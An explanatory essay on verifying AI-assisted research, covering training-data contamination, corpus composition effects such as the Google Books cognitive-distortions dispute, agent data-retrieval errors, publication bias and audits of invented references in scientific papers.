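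Deciding where the list should end is hard because the axioms of geometry also imply the theorem, so removing everything that implies it would leave nothing to derive it from. If the tester removes too little, the model can reconstruct the theorem from a remaining formula. Removing too much, or damaging the model's general ability to reason, could make it fail for reasons unrelated to recall. As a control, the tester could ask the same model to prove an unrelated theorem of similar difficulty before and after the removal.

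*Unlearning as Ablation* is a position paper that outlines a small pilot in mathematics and algorithms but doesn't run it, so it provides no evidence on whether current models can pass the test. Another obstacle, which Zhang and Stadie point out, is that a model can use related knowledge to reconstruct content that unlearning was supposed to erase.

### Strong models and clean models

A checker currently has to choose between strong models that may have seen the answer and models that haven't seen it but are too weak to discover much. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The test also measured the probability each model assigned to the authentic historical answers. Talkie's base version came first in every category on that measure, which shows that it reproduces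 the period's language well.

More old text will only partly close the gap. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text than a 1930 one.

If a model trained only on earlier text derives a later result, it probably didn't recall it, but if it fails, it may just be too weak. A strong model that produces an old result may have remembered it. A reasonable compromise is to test a strong model, without internet access, on a result published after its release. The gradient descent proof that GPT-5 Pro partly reproduced was a small test of this kind. Suitable results are limited, though, and each new model makes many of them unusable.

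### Predicting results that don't exist yet

The cleanest test is to ask for a prediction before anyone has obtained the result. No training text, search page or catalogue error can reveal the outcome, and whoever writes the question doesn't know it either. The tester doesn't have to restrict the model's knowledge or its access to current search results.

The predictions need a public timestamp and a scoring rule fixed in advance. The tester should publish every prediction, not only the successful ones. The tester also needs a forecast to compare them with, such as one from specialists or from a simple rule that next year's value will equal this year's. If everyone in the field expects the same outcome, a correct prediction is weak evidence that the model can discover anything.

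This test takes a lot of work because somebody has to run the experiments. Suppose a simple rule predicts yes-or-no outcomes correctly half the time, and a model's true accuracy is 60%. A tester needs about 194 independent predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. If each prediction requires a forty-hour experiment, the test takes nearly 7,800 hours. The results may also take months or years, and developers may have replaced the model by then.

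Testing a model on forecasts of public events costs less, because the events happen anyway. ForecastBench, the source of Zhang and colleagues' control questions, draws a new set of questions every two weeks. But a model that forecasts elections or prices well may not be able to predict the outcome of a chemistry experiment. For a particular scientific claim, it may be more practical to ask the agent for a few specific predictions that would fail if the claim were false, and to start with the one whose experiment costs the least.

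## Checking whether a trend comes from the make-up of the text collection

Researchers count words in a corpus, a collection of texts treated as data, to study how attitudes or writing styles change. The corpus-wide average can change over time because the mix of texts changes, even if the writing within each kind of text stays the same. This is called a composition effect. A permutation test won't expose it, because the change did occur in the corpus and is usually far too large to be due to chance.

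### How a changed mix creates a trend

Suppose a phrase occurs 40 times per million words in fiction and 10 times per million in non-fiction, in every year. In an invented corpus, fiction supplies 20% of the words in 1980 and 50% in 2020. The overall rates are then

1980: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 per million

2020: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 per million

The overall rate rises by 56%, although novelists and non-fiction writers use the phrase exactly as often as before.

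If the rate is known for each kind of text, a short calculation separates the two sources of change. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955 for comparing populations:

change in overall rate = mix part + within-group part

mix part = sum over groups of (change in share × average rate)

within-group part = sum over groups of (change in rate × average share)

"Average" here means the average of the first and last year. In the example, the mix part is 0.3 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 9, which is the whole rise. The table adds two variations with the same shift towards fiction:

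| Rate in fiction | Rate in non-fiction | Overall rate | Mix part | Within-group part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 → 40 | 10 → 10 | 16 → 25 | +9.0 | 0 |
| 40 → 44 | 10 → 10 | 16 → 27 | +9.6 | +1.4 |
| 40 → 32 | 10 → 8 | 16 → 20 | +8.1 | −4.1 |

In the last row, both kinds of writer use the phrase a fifth less than before, but the overall rate rises by a quarter. A researcher who saw only the overall rate would wrongly conclude that writers were using the phrase more.

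With two groups, the mix part equals the change in share multiplied by the gap between the groups' average rates. A composition effect therefore occurs only if the mix changes and the phrase is more common in one kind of text than in another. The arguments over Google Books are about how large those two quantities are.

### The surge of cognitive distortions

In July 2021, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues, in *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, reported signs of rising distress in more than 14 million books. Cognitive distortions are habits of thought that therapists associate with depression and anxiety, such as expecting disaster or labelling oneself a failure. A panel of therapy experts drew up 241 short English phrases meant to signal such thinking, including "I am a", "everyone thinks" and "will be". There were 435 counterparts in Spanish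 and 296 in German. A program counted the phrases regardless of context, so "I am a lady" counted as much as "I am a loser".

For each year since 1895, Bollen and colleagues divided the count of every phrase by the number of sentences and converted the result to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations from the phrase's long-term average. In books published in the United States, the phrases declined for most of the twentieth century, reached a low in 1978 and then climbed to almost two standard deviations above nearly any level since 1900. The phrases began to climb in 1984 in Spanish and in 2007 in German. Bollen and colleagues suggested that large populations might be under growing stress and mentioned inequality and social media as possible reasons, but made no causal claim.

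Within days, the historian Benjamin Schmidt objected on Twitter that "everything they find is explained by Google ingesting different books". According to Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021), Schmidt pointed out that Google had scanned the older books in libraries but got newer ones from publishers under agreements. The mix changed sharply around 2000, and the share of fiction rose. Phrases about personal experience are more common in novels than in legal treatises, as are words like "toes" and "hair", which are not signs of depression.

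Bollen and colleagues used the 2020 edition of the corpus, which made this hard to check. Schmidt remarked that academic articles had accompanied the 2009 and 2012 editions, but that the 2020 edition seemed "basically undocumented" (quoted in a blog post by Benzon, 2021, which has the same title as the study).

Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021) then made the case formally in a letter to the same journal, *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*. Bollen and colleagues replied in *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language*, which restates the letter's main points. One is a regression showing that the more typical a word is of fiction, the more its use rose. Another is that the distortion phrases followed the same trend as the ordinary words in them.

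#### An earlier warning about scientific texts

Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds had already warned in 2015 that scientific texts made up a growing share of the Google Books corpus throughout the 1900s. As a result, phrases typical of academic articles surged, including mentions of years, which come from citations. Of the English data sets they compared, only the second edition of the fiction collection was largely free of this effect.

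Bollen and colleagues discussed the warning in their original article. They reasoned that technical writing contains few of their phrases, so more of it would lower the counts, whereas they had found a rise. This reasoning holds if the corpus kept becoming more technical, but not if the mix later turned back towards fiction, as Schmidt says it did. A growing share of scientific books could also explain the long decline before 1978, since it would lower the counts even if no author's habits had changed.

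#### The null model

Bollen and colleagues' first defence was a null model, which shows the trend to expect from random phrases. They drew 10,000 sets of 241 random phrases from the same corpus, each with as many one-word, two-word and longer phrases as their own list. Each random phrase had to occur in at least 100 of the 125 years. The distortion phrases rose well above the random sets in recent decades. In their reply, they write that the null model "specifically controls for" changes in the make-up of the corpus.

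I don't think the null model used by Bollen and colleagues rules out a composition effect. Its random phrases have the right length and cover enough years, but they are not matched on how much they lean towards fiction. Suppose half of them occur 40 times per million words in fiction and 10 times in non-fiction, and the other half show the reverse pattern. If fiction grows from 20% to 50% of the corpus, the frequency of the first half rises from 16 to 25 per million words and that of the second half falls from 34 to 25, so the average stays at 25. A phrase that leans towards fiction would rise against this flat average purely because the mix changed, and comparing it with the null model would make that rise look like a real change in usage.

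The random sets address a different worry, that any list of phrases chosen today will seem to rise because it reflects current language. A null model for the fiction problem would need phrases that are unrelated to distorted thinking but as overrepresented in fiction as the distortion phrases.

#### The fiction check

The reply also contains better evidence. Bollen and colleagues calculated that their phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall, and that the growth of fiction would raise their frequency by only 16% between 1980 and 2019. That estimate is plausible, because if fiction went from 20% to 50% of the corpus, as in the invented example, a 43% gap would produce a rise of almost exactly 16%.

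They describe 16% as much less than the observed shift, but the reply doesn't give the shift as a percentage, and it can't be calculated from a z-score alone. If a phrase occurs 100 times per million sentences on average, with a standard deviation of 8, a 16% rise is two standard deviations, about the size of the published surge. If the standard deviation is 40, the same rise is only 0.4 standard deviations. A reader would need the raw rates to judge how much of the surge the growth of fiction could explain.

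In the most direct test, Bollen and colleagues subtracted the counts in Google's fiction collection from those in the English corpus and repeated the analysis. The curve hardly changed, which is strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that books Google labels as fiction produced the surge. The English phrases began to rise in 1978 and passed their 1910s level by 1999, so a change of suppliers around 2000 can't explain the first two decades of the rise.

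However, the subtraction removes only one kind of book. Memoirs, self-help books and popular advice also contain many sentences that begin with "I am a", and they remain in the corpus. If publishers supplied more of these books and fewer legal and technical works than libraries had, the phrases would become more common in non-fiction too. The literary historian Ted Underwood describes a similar possibility for words about moral values. Their apparent decline in Google's data may reflect a decline in conduct books and saintly biographies. The subtraction also covers only English, so it doesn't test the surges in Spanish and German.

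Bollen and colleagues reply that the frequency of ordinary words must rise and fall with the phrases that contain them, since nobody can write "completely bad" without writing "completely" and "bad". That is true of rare words but not of common ones, because "I am a" makes up too small a share of all uses of "a" to drive its frequency. If the separate words predict the rise in the phrases, the books contain more everyday, personal language in general. A real change in writing could produce that, and so could a different selection of books.

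The German counts of Bollen and colleagues' phrases peaked around both world wars, which is their strongest evidence that the phrases track distress. But war also changes which books publishers print and libraries keep. Koplenig's *Analyzing lexical change in diachronic corpora* (2016) devotes a chapter to reconstructing what the German corpus contained during the Second World War, because Google's data set lacks the descriptive records that would show it.

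Neither side has shown how much of the surge came from the changing mix of books. Schmidt and colleagues' regression shows that words leaning towards fiction rose, but a correlation across words doesn't measure the mix's effect on this particular surge. The fiction check puts an upper limit on the effect of novels but leaves the effect of everything else in the mix unknown. A calculation like the one above would answer the question if someone knew the genre and source of every book, but Google has never published the detailed composition of the corpus.

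### Other artifacts and the signs they leave

A changed balance of genres is only one way for a corpus to produce a false trend. Most of the others leave a sign that a reader can look for:

| Artifact | How it produces a trend | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanning errors | Software misreads one word as another, more often in old or faded print | The counted word isn't on the scanned page |
| Duplicates and reprints | The same text counts several times | Identical passages; old-fashioned words surge in a recent year |
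| Changed source | A new supplier delivers different kinds of text | Many unrelated words jump in the same year |
| Wrong dates | Texts count towards the wrong year | Words appear before the thing they name existed |
| Uneven coverage | Some years lack certain publishers or journals | The number of texts jumps or drops between neighbouring years |
| Boilerplate | Headings, advertisements or web code count as writing | The word keeps occurring in the same position or the same sentence |

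Reprints had an easily recognised effect on Google Books. Broadstreet reports that "thou", "thy" and "thee" all spiked around 2016. Publishers were selling many new editions of old books, which entered the corpus under their new dates.

In *Using big data to track major shifts in human cognition* (2022), DeDeo dropped words from his newspaper word counts because of two other artifacts. Scanning errors generated many false matches for "hunch", and "unit", "model" and "size" seemed to come largely from advertisements.

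Boilerplate can produce very large apparent changes in word frequency. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) looked for words that had become more common since chatbots arrived. In a control year before ChatGPT existed, the method reported words at thirty times their expected frequency. Section headings in structured abstracts and a changed mix of journals caused this. If Lee had run the method only on recent years, the same artifacts could have been mistaken for an effect of AI.

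A language's data can also be too contaminated to repair. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) excluded Hungarian from its study of news because web markup and program code had created false growth in word counts.

### How studies of AI's effect on scientific prose handle the problem

Research on how language models change writing is a hard case for this check, because the mix of scientific papers has shifted during the same years. If artificial intelligence papers make up a growing share, words that have always been common in them will become more common overall. Three studies from 2026 deal with this in different ways.

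#### Placebo years and a fixed panel

Lee collected 398,296 Korean abstracts from 2,282 journals, published between 2018 and August 2026. For each word, Lee drew a straight line through the early years, extended it to a later year and measured

excess = share of abstracts with the word − share expected from the line

The verb *sisahada* ("suggest" or "imply") appeared in 21.4% of the 2026 abstracts, 16.1 percentage points above the expected 5.3%.

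Lee tested the method on placebo years, which are years before ChatGPT that the method treats as if they came after it, to see how much excess it reports when no chatbot can have affected the abstracts. Any excess in those years must come from chance, ordinary changes in language or the mix of texts. It was between 0.1 and 2.2 points, far below 16.1. However, a placebo test can only reveal problems that already existed in the placebo years, so it would miss a new source of texts that joined the collection in the same year as the chatbot.

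Lee therefore also used a fixed panel of journals, so that new ones couldn't change the mix, and capped each year at the same number of abstracts. The first download had covered 2018 and 2021 poorly, and a second one filled the gaps. The typical words became more common within about nine out of ten journals that had enough abstracts to tell, which a change in the mix of journals can't explain.

Journals can still change which subjects they cover. Lee used a set of such words to estimate that language models had processed at least 33.0% of the 2026 abstracts. The estimate fell to 14.7% when Lee kept only the words that three language models all classed as matters of style. Part of that drop occurs because a shorter list catches fewer abstracts. The smaller figure is still safer for a reader worried about subject matter, and it remains well above 2.9, the highest placebo result for a set of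 words.

Lee also had 47,165 Vietnamese abstracts but used them only for a rough comparison. That collection is much smaller and has no usable control, so Lee did not estimate AI use from it.

#### Separate trends for each field

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, examined 638,937 preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a line to the months before an event and measures whether the level or slope changes afterwards:

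*y* = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since the event

Here *y* is the monthly average of a feature such as word length, and "after" is 0 before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 1 from then on. β₁ is the slope before November 2022, β₂ is the jump in that month and β₃ is the change in slope.

The equation can't distinguish a change in writing from a change in the make-up of the collection, so Hubarava and Ineichen fitted it separately to artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. They also divided each field into at most ten topics and repeated the analysis within each one, to check whether fast-growing topics accounted for the changes.

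The increase in word length sped up in all four fields, so a change in the mix of fields can't be the reason. The trend in hedging words such as "may" turned upwards in medicine but downwards in the other three fields, so a pooled analysis could show either direction, depending on how many medical papers it contained.

Hubarava and Ineichen limit their claims to preprint titles and abstracts and don't attribute individual changes to language models. The medical results deserve some extra caution because the medical collection starts in June 2019. Most of its baseline therefore falls in the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical researchers were writing about an unusual mix of subjects.

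#### Control words

Juzek compared news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024 in 34 languages. For each language, Juzek had a language model complete thousands of half-sentences and listed the 20 words the model overused most compared with the human originals. These words became 15.1% more common on average in the later news. As a control, Juzek tracked 20 words that the model used about as often as people did, and these became 4.5% less common.

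The controls make it unlikely that content words in general were rising. But Juzek chose them by how often the model uses them, not by the kind of article they appear in, so they have the same weakness as Bollen and colleagues' random phrases. For example, "emphasize" and "revolutionize" may be more common in business news. If so, a larger share of business news in the collection would make these two words more frequent without necessarily doing the same to the controls.

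Statistical significance doesn't show whether a trend comes from the make-up of the collection, because with billions of words a test will detect almost any difference between two collections, whatever caused it. The change in the AI-favoured words was significant in all 34 languages, including the eight in which those words became less common.

According to Lee, Juzek's news study found a decline in Korean and attributed it to the make-up of the corpus. Lee's own results suggest another possibility, because the change in Korean abstracts began only in late 2024, at the very end of the period Juzek studied. Attributing a trend to a change in the corpus's make-up also requires evidence.

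### When an agent fetches the texts

Bollen and colleagues used a fixed data set that anyone can download. An agent, by contrast, often chooses the sources, writes the search and collects the texts itself, so the make-up of the corpus depends on decisions that the paper may not mention. A download that failed halfway can also affect the make-up.

Suppose a digital library holds 500 novels and 500 works of non-fiction of equal length for each of two years, and the phrase again occurs 40 times per million words in the novels and 10 times in the non-fiction. The overall rate is 25 in both years. For the first year, the library's server sends the non-fiction first, and the download stops after 625 texts. The agent now has 500 works of non-fiction but only 125 novels, so fiction makes up 20% of the sample. It finds a rate of 16 in the first year and 25 in the second, a rise caused entirely by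 the 375 missing novels.

Agents do make mistakes of this kind with databases. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 120 requests for virus genome records from a large public collection. A typical request named a virus and about six conditions, such as the host, the region and a range of dates. Experts had counted the matching records by hand, and each agent tried every request three times.

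| Agent | Exact count, on its own | Exact count, with a retrieval program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

Agents found too few records when they stopped partway through a long download, which the database delivers in batches of up to 1,000. They found too many when they applied a condition wrongly. Searches can also miss records that store information in unexpected places. For example, three influenza records from Korea give the region only as "Asia" and mention Korea in the name of the virus, so searching the location field for "Korea" misses them.

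*Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, shows how such errors affect a conclusion. For one request, Claude Sonnet 4 had to retrieve Ebola genomes from the first months of the 2014 West African epidemic. The correct number of records was 266, but it returned 106, 15 and 5 when given the same request three times.

Luebbert's team used each set to estimate when the viruses last had a common ancestor, which indicates when the outbreak began. The complete set gave January 2014, in line with earlier research. One of the two smallest sets gave 1922, which is clearly suspect. The set of 106 gave April 2014, which looks reasonable, but it contained no records from Guinea, and that gap moved the estimated start of the epidemic about three months later.

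Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the six agents. Stronger agents make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to notice. GPT-5.5 gave almost identical counts each time it repeated a request, yet about 9% of its answers were wrong, so rerunning the same agent would seldom reveal an error. The test also compared only the number of records, so it would miss cases where an agent returned the wrong records but the correct count.

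The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of gget virus, a program that returns the same records each time it gets the same request. Most of the remaining errors arose when agents filtered its correct results again. For a corpus of texts, the equivalent is to download a numbered edition with a tested program and record the search, the date and the number of texts received. All but three of Nasri and colleagues' requests also included a latest release date, so records added later wouldn't change the answer.

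Luebbert's Ebola analysis was a demonstration, and no agent had announced its result as a discovery. The expectation that agents will report composition effects as findings comes mainly from human researchers' experience, together with these retrieval errors.

### The checks in order

The reader can start with a table that shows, for each year, how many texts and words the corpus contains and what share comes from each genre, publisher, journal or supplier. Making the table takes minutes if the agent saved the records. It would reveal the missing novels in the library example and the missing Guinean genomes. If the shares stay level, a changed mix of those groups can't explain the trend. If nobody can produce the table, as with Google Books, the trend describes an unknown selection of texts.

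When the shares do change, the next step is to stratify, or calculate the trend separately within each group. A real change in language use should normally appear in several groups. In the invented corpus, both lines are flat, so the investigation can stop there. Following only the sources present in every year is a similar check, but the result does not cover newer sources.

Stratifying removes only the differences between the listed groups. Fiction could shift from third-person adventure stories to first-person romances while its total share stays the same, so any group that still shows the trend is worth splitting further. Very small groups give unreliable rates, which limits how finely the groups can be split.

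Several groups produce several lines, and a reader may want one number. Reweighting gives every year the same mix:

adjusted rate = sum over groups of (fixed share × that year's rate)

With fiction fixed at 35%, the invented phrase has an adjusted rate of 0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 10 = 20.5 in both years. The choice of mix can change the trend if the groups move in different directions. Suppose the phrase rises from 40 to 44 in fiction and falls from 10 to 9 in non-fiction. The adjusted rate stays at 16 under the 1980 mix but rises from 25 to 26.5 under the 2020 mix. A paper should report both results, because an agent that tries several mixes can pick the one that gives the best trend.

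Control words can help even when nobody knows the genre of each text. They should be about as common as the phrase under study, lean towards fiction to the same degree, and have no connection with the hypothesis. A separate collection, labelled as fiction and non-fiction, can show how strongly each word leans towards fiction. For Bollen and colleagues' phrases, words such as "toes" and "hair" would be a start. If these words rise as much as the phrases do, the meaning of the phrases doesn't explain the rise. With 200 control words, of which 5 rise at least as much as the phrase, the chance that an ordinary word would rank as high as the phrase is about (1 + 5) ÷ (1 + 200), or 3%. Researchers should also run the same analysis on a placebo period, before the supposed cause existed.

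Finally, the trend should appear in a second corpus assembled in a different way. Another edition of Google Books isn't different enough, because it draws on many of the same suppliers. Broadstreet recommends a search tool for the HathiTrust library that lets users divide books by subject class and place of publication.

A follow-up to the Google Books dispute shows the value of checking a second corpus. Scheffer, Bollen and two colleagues reported in December 2021 that words associated with rationality had risen in books from 1850 until the 1980s and then fallen, while words about feeling had done the opposite. According to Language Log's *Language meets literature; rationality vs. experience; fiction vis-à-vis nonfiction*, they had learned to separate fiction from non-fiction, and the reversal occurred in both. They also found the pattern in *The New York Times*, though DeDeo notes that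 it was much weaker there. The balance between the two groups of words shifted by about 50% in the newspaper, compared with a factor of three in books.

DeDeo repeated the newspaper analysis and added *The Guardian* and two local American papers. The long rise in rationality words appeared in all four papers, but the later fall was less consistent. *The Guardian* peaked in the 1950s, thirty years before the books, and the local papers declined only slightly. None of the papers showed the acceleration after 2000 that Scheffer and colleagues had linked to social media. The newspapers therefore support the rise, but much of the recent fall may come from which books Google happened to collect. Even the rise shows only what people published, not what they read, because a monograph with a few hundred readers counts as much in Google Books as a bestseller.

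## Checking the published literature that an AI system relies on

An agent usually supports its hypotheses and conclusions with published papers. These papers are a corpus too, and its contents depend on what researchers write up, what journals accept and what search tools return. An agent can analyse its own data correctly and still reach a false conclusion because the earlier work it cites is one-sided, retracted or nonexistent.

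### How missing null results mislead

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results more often than null results, which show no effect. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan cites a 2014 study of social science experiments. In that study, strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published and 60 points more likely to be written up.

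Suppose 40 laboratories test an effect that doesn't exist, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, two laboratories will get a positive result and 38 won't. If only the two positive results are published, a system that searches the literature will find two papers for the effect and none against it.

Suppose the system initially gives the effect a 10% chance of being real and assumes that an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time. Each positive paper then multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.05, or 16:

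odds after two papers = (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × 16 × 16 = 28.4

The system now has 97% confidence in a false claim, although both papers report their results honestly. Each null result would have multiplied the odds that the claim is true by 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or 0.21, so publishing four of the 38 null results would have lowered the system's confidence to 5%.

The calculation is wrong because it ignores how many attempts produced the two positive results. If a reader knew that 40 laboratories had tried, the two successes would be strong evidence against the effect, since a real effect would have produced about 32.

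Chauhan describes the size of the problem with a "null result gap":

gap = share of published claims presented as successful − share of published claims that hold up

For psychology, this is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 36% comes from a project that repeated 100 psychology studies, but Chauhan only assumes the 92%. The estimates for drug discovery (0.60) and cancer biology (0.35) are rough too, and a failed replication doesn't prove the original claim was false.

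Chauhan argues that AI systems widen the gap in three stages. Searches favour abstracts that support the hypothesis, summaries turn mixed evidence into a confident story, and automated reviewers reward fluent, positive claims. Multiplying assumed factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 gives an amplification of 2.18. Nobody has measured these factors in a working system. The calculation also can't show that amplification happens, because Chauhan's definition requires every factor to be at least 1. An agent that deliberately looked for failed replications could have a factor below 1. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) gives some reason for optimism, arguing that null results used to take too much work to find and read, but that language models can now search and summarise them in bulk.

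### Ego depletion and four failure modes

Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. Many early experiments and review articles supported it, but a large multi-laboratory replication in 2016 found little support. An agent that looks for ways to improve self-control and retrieves only the early papers could propose a programme based on ego depletion. An automated reviewer might then reward the proposal for its many citations. The error would come entirely from which papers the search returned, with nothing invented at any step.

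This is a thought experiment, and Chauhan didn't run it on any system. The failed replication is also famous enough that a current model's output may well include it. Claims whose failed replications got little attention are probably a greater risk.

The example illustrates the first of four failure modes that Chauhan describes:

| Failure mode | What happens | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
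| Confident rediscovery | A system proposes an idea that later studies refuted | A thought experiment |
| Ghost evidence accumulation | Several systems draw the same false claim from the same one-sided literature, and later systems cite them as independent sources | Invented references get into papers, which shows a possible route but not the accumulation itself |
| Replication laundering | One system cites another's claim as evidence, and the claim then returns as a confirmation | No direct evidence |
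| Confidence miscalibration | A system is highly confident in claims with little or no replication support | Models often fail to mention retractions, which is a related fault |

All four are arguments about what could happen. Chauhan calls the classification "conceptual rather than validated".

Replication laundering can happen without anyone making up a result. Suppose a clinic ran one trial of text reminders in 2015. Agent A writes a review that cites the trial and concludes that reminders work. Agent B cites the review in a paper on clinic scheduling and repeats the conclusion in its abstract. Agent C finds all three papers and reports that two later papers have confirmed the trial. But only one group of patients was ever tested, so the three papers together should multiply the odds that reminders work by 16 only once.

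A reader can find this loop by following the citations. It is harder to detect when agents A and B run on the same model and both learned about the trial in training, because they may then agree without citing each other or the trial.

### Invented references in medical papers

References to nonexistent papers are easier to count than circular arguments. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, which covered 2,471,758 papers that appeared between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a biomedical archive.

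CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a method for finding invented references. For each reference with an identifier, a program retrieved the record that the identifier pointed to and compared it with the title and other details that the citing paper gave. Filters then removed harmless mismatches, such as abbreviated titles. The program searched for the remaining mismatched references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as invented if it appeared in none of them. If the cited paper existed but the identifier was wrong, the program counted the reference as an ordinary error.

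Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references and classed 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as invented. The precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 were false alarms. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the audit did not estimate how many invented references it missed.

News reports quote two rates that are easy to confuse:

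| Period | Papers with at least one invented reference | Invented references per 10,000 papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 (3.5 per 10,000) | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 (21.8 per 10,000) | 51.3 in the last quarter |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 (36.1 per 10,000) | 56.9 |

The widely reported twelvefold rise refers to the number of invented references. The share of affected papers rose about tenfold.

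The rate was 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles and 10.6 for other papers. These figures must count affected papers, because the average for the whole collection is 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 invented references per 10,000. Reviews have longer reference lists, so their higher rate doesn't show that each reference is more likely to be invented. The higher rate still matters because doctors and guideline writers rely on reviews.

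Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's co-authors works. Many of these papers were recent, so some publishers may not have known about the problem yet.

The audit doesn't establish who or what invented the references. The sharp rise from mid-2024 fits the spread of chatbots, allowing for the usual publication delay, but "paper mills" that sell manuscripts may also have contributed. In an interview with China's National Business Daily, Topaz said that a chatbot had once inserted an invented reference into his commentary while he was using it to polish the text. He had checked the references, but the journal's editor was the one who noticed it. He also said that the audit did not measure harm to patients.

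#### A much higher estimate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central in August 2025, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint collections. Some real titles always fail to match, so they used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of mostly social science papers.

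The two studies cover different references. Topaz and colleagues checked only those with a PubMed identifier, about 77% of the total. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit could detect it only if the reference carried a wrong one, and it probably missed many invented references. The *Lancet* figure is therefore better read as a minimum. The method of Zhao and colleagues includes references without identifiers, but it can't identify which individual ones are invented. It would also count real sources if authors began citing more works that the databases don't cover, so the higher figure is an estimate that depends on the share of such citations staying stable.

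Peer review stops few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

### Invented references at an AI conference

Specialists in AI also miss invented references. GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding them, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 confirmed cases in about 1% of the papers (the page gives both 51 and 53 as the number of affected papers). At least three reviewers had read each paper.

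Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classed 66 of the 100 references as entirely invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. One of the mixtures cites a real paper but gives the wrong conference, adds one author and leaves out two. The *Lancet* audit would not have counted that case because the title exists, so the two studies' rates aren't comparable. Some references had working links that led to unrelated papers, which was the main fault in 4 cases and a secondary one in 29. Checking that a link opens is therefore not enough to confirm a reference.

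Ansari suggests that one invented reference spread through training data, because its title had appeared in an earlier preprint. But the preprint and the conference paper that cite it are both called "NFL-BA" and describe the same technique, so the preprint is almost certainly an earlier version of the conference paper. The simpler explanation is that the authors copied their own reference list, so the case is not good evidence that models inherit invented references from one another.

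### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which has no scientific meaning, is a better-documented case of an error entering language models. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist flagged it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published papers. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found it in several other papers and suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the page would join them.

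A second likely source is mistranslation from Persian. The AI Incident Database lists papers from 2017 and 2019 in which the phrase arose this way. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. A Persian source also fits Magazinov's observation that most of the papers he found had authors from Iran.

Researchers found that GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 could reproduce the phrase, which they called a "digital fossil" in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (The Conversation, 2025). A likely source is Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use for training, but this is unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether the models learned the phrase from the scanned article, the mistranslations or later copies.

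The phrase alone doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote a paper, because it was in print before ChatGPT existed. But it shows why the number of papers containing a claim is weak evidence for that claim. A search engine would return many uses of this term, and a reader who traced them back would find a scanning error and a translation error instead of a technique. Retraction Watch reported that even the publisher Elsevier defended the term.

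### Do AI tools notice retractions?

Journals retract papers they no longer consider reliable, for example because of fabricated data or a serious mistake. Retracted papers usually stay online, and copies on other websites may carry no warning.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 widely discussed retracted papers. The models called 82% to 88% of them not retracted. They wrongly called a sound paper retracted in only about 0.1% of their answers. Thelwall instructed the models to answer from the title and abstract, and they often replied that the text didn't mention a retraction, so their answers may understate how much they could recall.

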